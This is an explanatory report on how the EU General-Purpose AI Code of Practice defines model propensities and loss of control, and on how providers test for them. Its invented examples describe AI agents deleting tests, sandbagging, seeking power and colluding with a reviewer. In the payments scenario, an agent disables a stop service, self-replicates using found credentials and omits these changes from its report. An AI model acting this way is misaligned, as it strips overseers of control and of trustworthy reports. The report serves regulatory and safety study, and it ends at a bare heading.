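# Model Propensities and Loss of Control in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

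## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and who must follow it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. It helps AI companies comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers only the most advanced models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company that follows this chapter examines both what its model can do and what it tends to do, and must always assess the risk that people lose control of the model.

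In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had warned that events such as the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by "rogue" OpenAI agents were likely to recur. To explain an incident of that kind, an investigator needs to know why the agents used their skills as they did, as well as what they were able to do.

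### Capability, propensity and affordance

A learner driver illustrates the chapter's three main terms. The driving test measures capability by checking that the driver can steer, brake and park. The driver could presumably also reach 180 km/h on an empty road. A tendency to speed when late for work is a propensity, and the test reveals little about it because few people speed in front of an examiner. Affordances are what the situation allows the driver to do, which depends on things like having the keys, a fast car, an open motorway or a speed limiter. A reckless driver does less damage in a van that cannot exceed 50 km/h, and a powerful car is less dangerous with a cautious driver.

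Appendix 1.3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter contains the definitions for AI models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, reproduces the official English text on its web page *Safety & Security Chapter*. The appendix lists fourteen capabilities, including operating autonomously, evading human oversight and detecting when an evaluation is under way. Propensities "encompass inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns", and the first of the ten examples is misalignment with human intent. A single list covers affordances and other features of a model's setting, including access to tools, computing power and physical systems, the level of human oversight, and the number of users.

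### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and reserves its most demanding duties for those "with systemic risk". Whether a model falls into this class depends on its capabilities. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The Act's preamble uses the same wording in *Recital 111*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to those high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses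 and products that build on the model.

Under Article 51, a model can enter the class in two ways, set out in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page (consolidated at 27 July 2026). The first is for technical tools, including benchmarks, to show that the model has high-impact capabilities. The second is for the Commission to decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria the Commission must consider in making that decision, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation.

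In practice, a model's classification depends largely on how much computation its training used. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which is ten million billion billion steps of arithmetic. The amendments of July 2026 kept this figure, although Article 51 obliges the Commission to change it when technical progress makes that necessary. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the classification. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that under the Commission's guidelines the provider must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk.

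The computing threshold fits the definition of high-impact capability less well each year, because the threshold is fixed and more models will pass it, while the definition is relative to the best models of the day. The experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these duties. In a statement accompanying the final text, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise it, look at measures other than computing power, or give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

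The AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act). A business that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### What Article 55 requires, and where the Act mentions control

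Providers in the class owe four duties on top of those that apply to all general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces them in full. A provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources", whether they arise from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
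- track, document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these duties mentions propensities. The best legal basis for considering them is the reference to sources in the second duty. Appendix 1.3 of the Code, titled "Sources of systemic risks", lists propensities alongside capabilities and affordances. On this reading, a provider that has examined only its model's capabilities has left out another kind of source.

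The Act does mention control briefly in recital 110. As quoted on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, it reports that international approaches have identified a need to pay attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists a model's level of autonomy and its access to tools among the conditions that influence systemic risk. A recital helps courts and officials interpret a law but creates no duty. Recital 110 has its practical effect here through the Code, because Appendix 1.4 cites it as part of the basis for four "specified" risks, including loss of control, that every signatory must assess.

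Under Annex XI as adopted in 2024, the Act's list of required technical documentation, providers of systemic-risk models must describe, where applicable, their adversarial testing and their "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". The requirement is binding, but it concerns what the provider did to the model, so a provider could describe its alignment training in detail without supplying any evidence of how the model behaves afterwards.

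A sceptical provider could argue that a duty to study tendencies goes beyond the Act, because Article 3(65) ties every systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The counterargument is that tendencies and capabilities are hard to separate in this field. A tendency to resist shutdown matters little in a model too weak to act on it, but becomes a risk specific to advanced capabilities once the model is strong enough. The counterargument seems to fit the phrase "including their sources" better, but the wording is open to dispute, and the EU's courts would make the final decision.

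### What the Code is

The Code turns Article 55's few lines into working instructions. The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking as chairs and vice-chairs, and they spent nine months on several drafts, with comments from providers, civil society and other experts. The result has three separately authored chapters, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page presents. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with models in the systemic-risk class, and it consists of ten commitments:

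1. adopt a Safety and Security Framework, the company's standing document on how it manages systemic risk;
2. identify the systemic risks that stem from the model;
3. analyse each of them;
4. decide whether the risks are acceptable, and whether to proceed;
5. implement safety mitigations;
6. protect the model against theft and unauthorised access;
7. send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, a Model Report;
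8. assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company;
9. track and report serious incidents;
10. keep further documentation and, where necessary, publish summaries.

Commitments 2 to 5 deal with model propensities. Commitment 2 makes loss of control part of every assessment, and Commitment 3 covers the testing. The other commitments also have a role outside the assessment itself.

The chapter's provisions differ in force depending on their wording. "Signatories will" introduces a commitment, "may" marks an option, and lists that begin with "examples" or "e.g." are illustrations. Under the chapter's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum set of items, to which others can be added. Under Measure 4.1, for example, signatories must define their risk tiers, the levels by which they judge whether a risk is acceptable, in terms of capabilities, and "may additionally" use propensities.

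### What signing changes

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must comply with Article 55 and can choose how to demonstrate that it does. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, and signatories can rely on adherence to it. The Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty, and said in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that its enforcement towards them would focus on whether they adhere to the Code. Signatories also sit on a taskforce under the AI Office that coordinates guidance and research and first met on 30 January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*).

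Signing the Code of Practice does not give a provider legal immunity. Only a harmonised standard, a European technical standard with special legal status, creates a presumption that a provider complies, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

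A provider that does not adhere to the Code, and has no such standard to follow, must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It has to make its own case that its methods satisfy Article 55. The Code probably shapes that case too. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, wrote that the Office expected companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. If Mätzler's account is representative, the AI Office uses the Code to assess even companies that rejected it.

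The duties arrived in stages, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models; new models must comply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 |

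In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers certain uses of AI. Enforcement against model providers still began on schedule, and the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 2027 deadline applies only to models released before August 2025. These include the drafters' examples of models in the class, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their successors had to comply from the day of release.

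### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's list contained 21 signatories of the whole Code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller or more specialised firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere and ServiceNow. The list had shrunk slightly, as Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. At least one company on an earlier version of the list, Accexible, no longer appeared, but all the large American companies that Kroet named were still listed.

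Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers propensities and loss of control. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. When it announced the decision in July 2025, xAI said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. He objected to the Code in general, not to the assessment of propensities. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories either. Any of these companies that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market must still give the Commission an assessment of that model's risks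 and their sources.

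## What the Code counts as a propensity and as loss of control

Appendix 1.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of risk that a provider has to assess, and ten of them are propensities. Appendix 1.4 defines loss of control partly in terms of those propensities. Both passages are short, and a provider has to settle several questions about what they mean before it can design a test.

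### The ten propensities

Appendix 1.3.2 lists widely different kinds of propensities and defines only lawlessness. The table gives an invented example of each. Several examples involve an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a command line.

| Propensity | What would count as an instance |
|---|---|
| 1. Misalignment with human intent | Told to fix a program that fails a test, the model deletes the test |
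| 2. Misalignment with human values | On an employer's instruction, the model screens out job applicants who belong to a trade union |
| 3. Tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways | Without any instruction to do so, the model misleads a customer to close a sale |
| 4. Tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure sources | The model cites a court ruling that does not exist |
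| 5. Discriminatory bias | The model gives people with foreign names lower credit scores, all else being equal |
| 6. Lack of performance reliability | The model completes a task on Monday and fails the same task on Tuesday |
| 7. Lawlessness | To speed up a job, the model copies patients' records to an unprotected server |
| 8. "Goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking" | After an operator changes its task, the agent carries on with the old one and gives itself administrator rights that neither task needs |
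| 9. "Colluding" with other AI models or systems | A model that reviews code helps a second model hide a security hole from staff |
| 10. Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems | Two agents keep undoing each other's changes until a service fails |

Hallucination, bias and unreliability are ordinary performance faults. An evaluator can usually recognise them by comparing a model's answer with the facts, with its treatment of another group, or with its earlier result on the same task. The appendix includes them alongside power-seeking because it covers sources of every systemic risk, not only loss of control. A model that misreads one laboratory result in a thousand does limited damage in a single clinic, but it could threaten public health if hospitals across Europe rely on it.

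Misalignment, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification concern what a model pursues, which a single output rarely shows. The model that deleted the test may aim for a passing result rather than a working program, or it may have wrongly taken the test to be outdated. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator has to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour persists.

Intent and values can also conflict. The model that screens out union members does what the employer intends but violates the applicants' rights. The Code does not specify whose intent counts, although the provider, the business customer and the user may each want something different. Measure 7.1 comes closest to a standard, since it requires the provider to set out the principles its model should follow and how the model should rank competing instructions. For values, the appendix gives the example of disregard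 for fundamental rights, which are at least written down in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Appendix 1.3.1 lists the capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, and Appendix 1.3.2 lists the tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways, with manipulation and deception as examples. A model that misleads customers unprompted has both the capability and the tendency.

The Code puts "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking" in quotation marks, presumably to avoid implying that models have human motives. "Goal-pursuing" is hard to apply on its own, because any agent that completes a task pursues a goal in some sense. The Code usefully counts resistance to goal modification only when it is "harmful", because providers want models to resist some attempts to change their goals. For example, they want a model to keep refusing to help make a nerve agent, however cleverly a user argues.

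Collusion and conflict arise only when models interact, and the Code defines neither. In the ordinary sense, models collude when they coordinate against the people they work for. Mis-coordination requires only that individually sensible actions cause harm together. If a model reviewing another model's work approves a security hole because both tend to miss that kind of flaw, that would probably count as unreliability rather than collusion, even though the hole reaches the finished product either way.

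Lawlessness means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties of a person in a similar position, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. The comparison with a person is necessary because the law places duties on people and companies, not on models. An assessor can ask what the law would require of an employee doing the agent's job. If data-protection law would bar the employee from copying patients' records to an unprotected server, an agent that does so without checking has shown lawlessness. "Reasonable regard" requires less than full compliance, so an agent that checked a software licence but misread an obscure clause would probably not count as lawless.

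Appendix 1.3 describes all its entries as "non-exhaustive, potential" sources of systemic risk. A provider that notices a tendency other than the ten listed, such as flattering users at the expense of the truth, should therefore consider it too. Because the entries are only potential sources, a listed one need not create risk in every model.

### The definition of loss of control

Appendix 1.4 defines loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Because of the word "or", the loss of any one of these abilities is enough:

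- **Direct:** people can get the model to do what they instruct and to stop doing what they forbid.
- **Modify:** people can change the model, for example by retraining it or replacing its standing instructions.
- **Shut down:** people can end its operation, including any copies it has started.

The definition doesn't put a number on "reliably". A stop command that works nine times out of ten would hardly be reliable enough for an agent with access to a power grid. The definition also doesn't mention severity, so a chatbot that ignores a request for a short answer has, in a trivial sense, escaped direction. Where such cases leave the meaning of Appendix 1 in doubt, a recital on interpretation has signatories read it in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research,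 likewise treat loss of control as a matter of degree.

The reference to "humans" makes it unclear whether releasing a model for anyone to download counts as loss of control. The provider can no longer modify or shut down the copies on other people's computers, but those people can, so on a literal reading humans still have control. A provider would be unwise to rely on that reading, because Appendix 1.3.3 lists release strategies and vulnerability to the removal of guardrails as sources of systemic risk.

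Loss of control also differs in structure from the other three specified risks. Samwald and colleagues define each of those as a risk "from enabling" something: attacks or accidents with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, or the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. In most such cases, a person has the harmful aim and the model provides the skill. Loss of control can happen without such a person because the aim may come from the model's own behaviour, so propensities matter more here than in the other three assessments.

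The definition names eight things from which the risk may emerge. Misalignment, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking behaviour match entries on the list of propensities. Another four match capabilities in Appendix 1.3.1:

- **Self-reasoning** is a model's ability to reason about itself, its implementation or its environment, including the ability to recognise an evaluation.
- **Self-replication** would let a model keep running after people shut down the copy they know about.
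- **Self-improvement** could make earlier test results out of date.
- **Autonomously creating or improving AI** overlaps with the capability to automate AI research and development, which could produce new models faster than people can check them.

Deception, the eighth, can be either a capability or a propensity. The glossary defines it as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. This includes behaviour in pursuit of goals that involve evading oversight, such as when a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. An evaluator does not have to prove that the model meant to mislead anyone, which helps because a model's intent is difficult to establish. But a model that gives every user the same invented fact would also seem to meet the definition, and most people would call that hallucination. For loss of control, the part about evading oversight is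 more useful. It also covers the ability to evade human oversight, a capability that Appendix 1.3.1 lists but the definition of loss of control omits.

The other three definitions introduce their details with "this includes", which marks a minimum under the glossary. The eight sources are linked more loosely to loss of control, which "may emerge" from them. A provider does not have to show that each source contributes to the risk in its model, but it would struggle to justify leaving one out without explanation.

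### How the drafts changed both terms

The first draft, from November 2024, listed seven "dangerous model propensities". The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), published a month later, dropped the word "dangerous" and added the description of propensities as inclinations or tendencies. It also added two propensities, lawlessness and conflict between models, for a total of nine. The final text reached ten by splitting misalignment with intent from misalignment with values. It also widened the tendency to deceive into a tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways, and added "harmful" before resistance to goal modification.

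The definition of loss of control changed more between drafts. In the first draft it meant the inability to control "powerful autonomous" models, and automated AI research was a separate risk. The second draft merged the two under a new name, "loss of human oversight", and gave evading oversight and a tendency to deceive as examples. The old name appears to have returned by the third draft, published in March 2025. A sample framework from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew mainly on that draft and listed "loss of control" among its four known risks.

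The final definition drops the words "powerful autonomous", so a provider cannot avoid it by arguing that its model is too weak or too dependent on people. It also drops oversight, so a model whose workings people cannot follow falls outside the definition unless this makes their ability to direct, modify or stop it unreliable.

The second draft would have required every signatory to consider another risk explicitly based on propensities, large-scale illegal discrimination caused by a model's tendencies. The final Code still lists discriminatory bias as a propensity and non-discrimination as an example of a concern to consider, but a provider can now conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind.

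The drafters also changed what providers must do with propensities. Under the first draft, providers would have sorted dangerous propensities into tiers of severity, whereas the final text makes propensities an optional part of risk tiers. However, the drafters extended the testing rule on elicitation (bringing out what a model can or will do) from capabilities alone to both capabilities and propensities. Providers therefore have a stronger duty to look for propensities than to set limits on them.

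Much of the recorded criticism concerned the Code's scope. In a note inside the second draft, the AI Office noted that "systemic risk" must mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code. It suggested that the list of risks might belong in the Office's own guidelines, but the list stayed in the Code. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that some provisions were too complex, inflexible or beyond the Act's requirements. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, complained that the third draft was moving away from transparency and the protection of fundamental rights. Both objections were to the draft as a whole, and they called for opposite changes. The drafters received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the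 second, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

### Where propensities bind a signatory

The word "propensities" appears throughout the final chapter, with varying force. Measure 2.1 refers to the sources in Appendix 1.3 without using the word itself.

| Provision | Role of propensities | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.3 | A material change in them is a ground for reassessing the Framework | Example |
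| Measure 2.1 | The provider analyses them as sources of possible systemic risks | Required |
| Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3.2 | Evaluations assess and bring out "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" | Required, subject to "and/or" |
| Measure 3.5 | Monitoring after release gathers information on the same four things | Required, subject to "and/or" |
| Measure 4.1 | Risk tiers may incorporate them | Optional |
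| Measure 5.1 | Filtering training data can prevent undesirable ones | Example |
| Measure 7.1 | The Model Report describes them and how they differ from those of the provider's other models | Required |
| Measure 7.3 | The Model Report describes how they may differ in future versions | Required |
| Measure 7.6 | A material change in them is a ground for updating the Model Report | Example |
| Measure 7.6 | If the model's capabilities, propensities and/or affordances have not changed, the provider can skip a six-monthly update | Condition of an exemption |
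| Appendix 2.2 | A known difference in them that could materially raise the risk rules out "similarly safe or safer" status | Condition of an exemption |

The argument that "and/or" lets a provider satisfy Measure 3.2 with capability tests alone is weakest for loss of control. Measure 3.2 also requires methods that are appropriate for the systemic risk, and the definition of loss of control lists misalignment and power-seeking among its origins. Measure 7.1 joins its terms with "and", so the provider has to describe the model's propensities whatever it chose to test. The chapter's recital on interpretation also favours readings that serve the assessment of systemic risk. A provider has more room to rely on capability tests for cyber offence, where a human attacker typically directs the model.

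Appendix 2.2 also has a gap. It lets a provider skip some duties, such as independent external evaluation, if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no known difference in propensities that could materially increase the risk. A provider that has never examined those propensities could meet the propensity condition because it knows of no difference. The appendix partly closes this gap by requiring a safety margin wide enough to cover missing information, and by denying the exemption where there are other reasonable grounds for concern.

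### Identifying the risks

Signatories carry out a full risk assessment at least before they place a model on the market, beginning with identifying risks. Measure 2.1 sets out two ways a risk can enter the assessment.

The first is an open search, in which the provider compiles a list of risks that its model could pose to the interests named in the Act's definition of systemic risk, such as public health or fundamental rights. It draws on general research, on what it knows about the model and similar ones, including incidents and near misses, and on information from the AI Office and the Act's scientific panel. It then analyses the sources of each risk and its nature, such as how fast the harm could happen and how hard it would be to reverse. At this point it considers the ten propensities and decides which risks on the list are systemic.

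The second route has no such filter, so every assessment must include the four specified risks. A provider may later conclude that the risk of losing control of its model is acceptable, but it cannot leave the risk out on the grounds that the model seems well behaved. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reads the Code the same way. METR (2025) built its later sample framework around both routes, with the four specified risks first and a search for others second.

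On a strict reading, the instruction to analyse sources applies only to the open search. Propensities instead enter the assessment of loss of control through that risk's definition and the evaluations that follow. The practical difference is small, but a provider documenting its reasoning would do better to cite Appendix 1.4 for this risk than to rely on Measure 2.1 alone.

### Writing a scenario

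Under Measure 2.2, the provider develops "appropriate" scenarios for each identified risk. The glossary describes these only as scenarios in which the risk might materialise, so the provider has to judge how many it needs and how detailed they should be. The provider then builds its risk modelling on the scenarios, and its testers must match the skills of any misuser in them. A vague scenario, such as "the model escapes human control", is of little use for modelling or testing.

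The Code has no template for risk scenarios, but Appendix 1.3 suggests including the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, and the setting. A loss-of-control scenario should also identify which ability people lose (to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model) and how they lose it.

A hypothetical company processes payments for shops and banks in several EU countries. It uses a coding agent, built on a provider's model, to edit and run code inside its systems. The agent does 10 million runs a year, or about 19 a minute, and each run starts with a task and ends with a report. The agent has a command line and can release changes to live systems. A second agent, built on the same model, reviews those changes, and staff read only a small sample. Staff can give the coding agent new instructions, change its settings, or end its processes with a stop service.

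1. An employee tells the agent to make a slow overnight job finish on time. The stop service keeps interrupting the job, so the agent disables it without permission. This is misalignment with intent.
2. The agent finds administrator credentials in a file and uses them to start copies of itself on other machines, so that the job will survive a restart. This combines power-seeking with the capability to self-replicate.
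3. In its report, the agent describes the faster job and omits both changes. If it does this regularly, the behaviour meets the glossary's definition of deception.
4. The reviewing agent approves the work, through either collusion or a shared blind spot.
5. Weeks later, the copies start to overwrite one another's changes to the payment software, and payments fail. Staff repair the stop service and end the original process, but the copies restart it. When staff change the settings, the copies restore the old ones.
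6. Payments fail in several countries for two days, until staff disconnect every affected machine.

By the fifth step, the company can no longer reliably modify the agent or shut it down. The company eventually regains control, so this is a limited case, but the harm is already considerable. The risk could also spread along the value chain because other companies run agents on the same model.

The outcome of the scenario depends on the model's tendencies, its access and the number of runs. If the model had the same skills but tended to ask before touching a safety control, the scenario would end at the first step. If the model couldn't reach the administrator credentials, the scenario would probably end at the second step, whatever the model's tendencies. Even if the agent disabled the stop service only once in every million runs, that would still happen about ten times a year in this one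 company.

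## How to test a model's propensities

In the payments scenario, the harm depends on how often the coding agent disables the stop service without permission. No one can work out that rate from the model's design, so the provider has to run the model many times and see what it does. Measure 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires such model evaluations, and Appendix 3 sets the standard they must meet.

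### What the Code requires

Measure 3.2 calls for evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary places the state of the art beyond best practice, which is the set of methods providers generally accept, so a provider can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one. A recital allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, but tests rarely prove that a tendency is absent.

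The evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model and look for unexpected behaviour. This matters for propensities because a fixed test finds only the tendencies its designers thought of. A test for blackmail, for example, would not reveal that an agent hides failed payments. The Code also gives other example methods, such as question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, simulations, red-teaming (a kind of adversarial testing) and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a bad trait in order to study it. The provider can choose among these methods if they suit the model and the risk.

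Appendix 3 applies to the full assessment that a provider carries out before release. Quick automated checks during development are exempt. The full evaluations need three qualities:

- **Internal validity:** the result is accurate for the test setting. If the agent disables the stop service only because of a bug in the simulated command line, the result is not valid. The glossary suggests large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and close reading of what the model did.
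- **External validity:** the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A provider can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from real use and how varied the environments are.
- **Reproducibility:** other researchers get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

External validity is probably the hardest of these to achieve for propensities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk report on a coding model, describes realistic propensity benchmarks as difficult to develop. Its section on propensities contains one test, of honesty.

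Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years of relevant work would indicate that someone is qualified. The teams also need enough staff, computing power and time. The Code's example of adequate time is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, teams get access to the model's chains of thought and its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. This access can help an evaluator find out why an agent disabled a stop service, which its actions alone may not show.

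Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access, information and time. A provider is exempt if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", or if the provider searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the provider must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

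The Code's glossary defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The Code does not settle whether this excludes a testing firm that earns much of its income from one provider's fees. In June 2026 the AI Office was still developing its requirements for independence and qualifications, and invited experts to an online workshop on them. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) listed in-depth evaluations of propensities as one kind of experience sought.

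### Provoked and unprompted behaviour

Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation. The provider must minimise the risk that a test fails to show the model's full capabilities or propensities, whether because the testers did too little to elicit them or because the model sandbagged (deliberately underperformed). Suitable techniques include giving the model more computing power, better tools or different prompts, and fine-tuning it (training it further).

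These techniques suit capability tests because a model that writes a working cyberattack in even one of five attempts has shown that it can write one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers have reported with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. One of the reported methods, "pass@5", counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

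The same method would exaggerate a propensity. An agent that disables a safety control in 1% of runs will do so at least once in 4.9% of batches of five runs. Fine-tuning causes a bigger problem because it could create the tendency that the test is meant to measure. If an evaluator trains a model to seek power and the model then does so, the result is mainly evidence that the training worked.

The glossary does not resolve this difficulty. It defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, in order to measure the full range that "can likely be attained". The word "likely" helps a little, because a provider can cite it to exclude tendencies that appear only in conditions no one is likely to create.

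Appendix 3.2 also sets two minimum requirements. Testers must match the skills of any relevant misuser, and they must test the model as people are expected to use it, including with the same tools. Loss of control may involve no misuser, so the second requirement matters more for this risk. For each propensity, a provider would do well to report separately how often the behaviour occurs in expected use and how often it occurs under pressure that the model could plausibly face.

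### Versions without safeguards

Evaluation teams also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. This may be a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. It is useful for testing capabilities, because a model that refuses to design a weapon may still be able to design one.

Whether removing a safeguard changes a model's propensities depends on the safeguard. A filter that blocks dangerous outputs is separate from the model, so removing it leaves the model's tendencies unchanged and makes them easier to see. Refusal training changes the model itself, so a helpful-only version is trained differently from the released version, and results from one may not apply to the other. The difference could go in either direction. A helpful-only agent might be more likely to disable a stop service when a user asks,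 but it might also be more likely to obey when staff tell it to stop.

A provider therefore needs results for both versions. The glossary supports this reading, because in risk assessment "model" generally covers the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no mitigations, and widely used versions. The unprotected version matters if someone could steal the model or remove its guardrails. It is also useful for comparison, because if the released agent leaves the stop service alone and the helpful-only agent disables it, the safe behaviour probably depends on the safety training. The provider would then have to test how well that training holds up, since Appendix 3.3 requires evidence that mitigations work, including under attack.

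### What common benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks are the cheapest source of evidence, but the best-known ones contain little about loss of control. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) matched 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the Code's lists of capabilities and propensities. They chose five of the benchmarks from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts.

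The researchers first labelled 597 questions by hand and used them to compare three AI models as classifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human labels most closely, scoring 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used it to classify all the questions. The study treats misalignment with intent and misalignment with values as one propensity, so it has nine propensities instead of the Code's ten.

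| Propensity | Questions | Average share of each benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Deploying capabilities in harmful ways | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Lawlessness | 1,353 | 0.8% |
| Misalignment with intent or values | 813 | 0.2% |
| Goal-pursuing, resistance or power-seeking | 15 | 0.1% |
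| Collusion with other AI | 0 | 0% |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can fall into several categories. Some of the larger figures are less reliable than they look. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, where a wrong answer may only reflect a lack of knowledge. Nearly all the questions on harmful deployment come from Humanity's Last Exam. The classifier applied this label to 1,852 of that benchmark's questions and the hallucination label to exactly the same number, so it may have assigned the two labels together, largely regardless of each question's content.

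Prandi and colleagues counted 844 questions relevant to loss of control, 0.4% of the total. Of these, 813 concern misalignment, and most of those are philosophy exam questions that test knowledge of ethical theories. A model could answer them all correctly and still disable a stop service. None of the six benchmarks has a question on evading human oversight, on self-replication and self-improvement, or on automating AI research.

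The study does not cover tests in which a model acts as an agent, and the researchers acknowledge that companies also commission specialised, often confidential evaluations. The findings therefore provide little evidence of how much testing providers do in private, but they do show that a provider can't meet Measure 3.2 for loss of control by submitting its scores on these benchmarks.

Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre also found that safety benchmarks for the Code's four specified risks were still in development. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommended reserving the most rigorous and costly safety evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. That would save money, but a provider might then discover a dangerous tendency only after the model could act on it.

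### Staged dilemmas and covert actions

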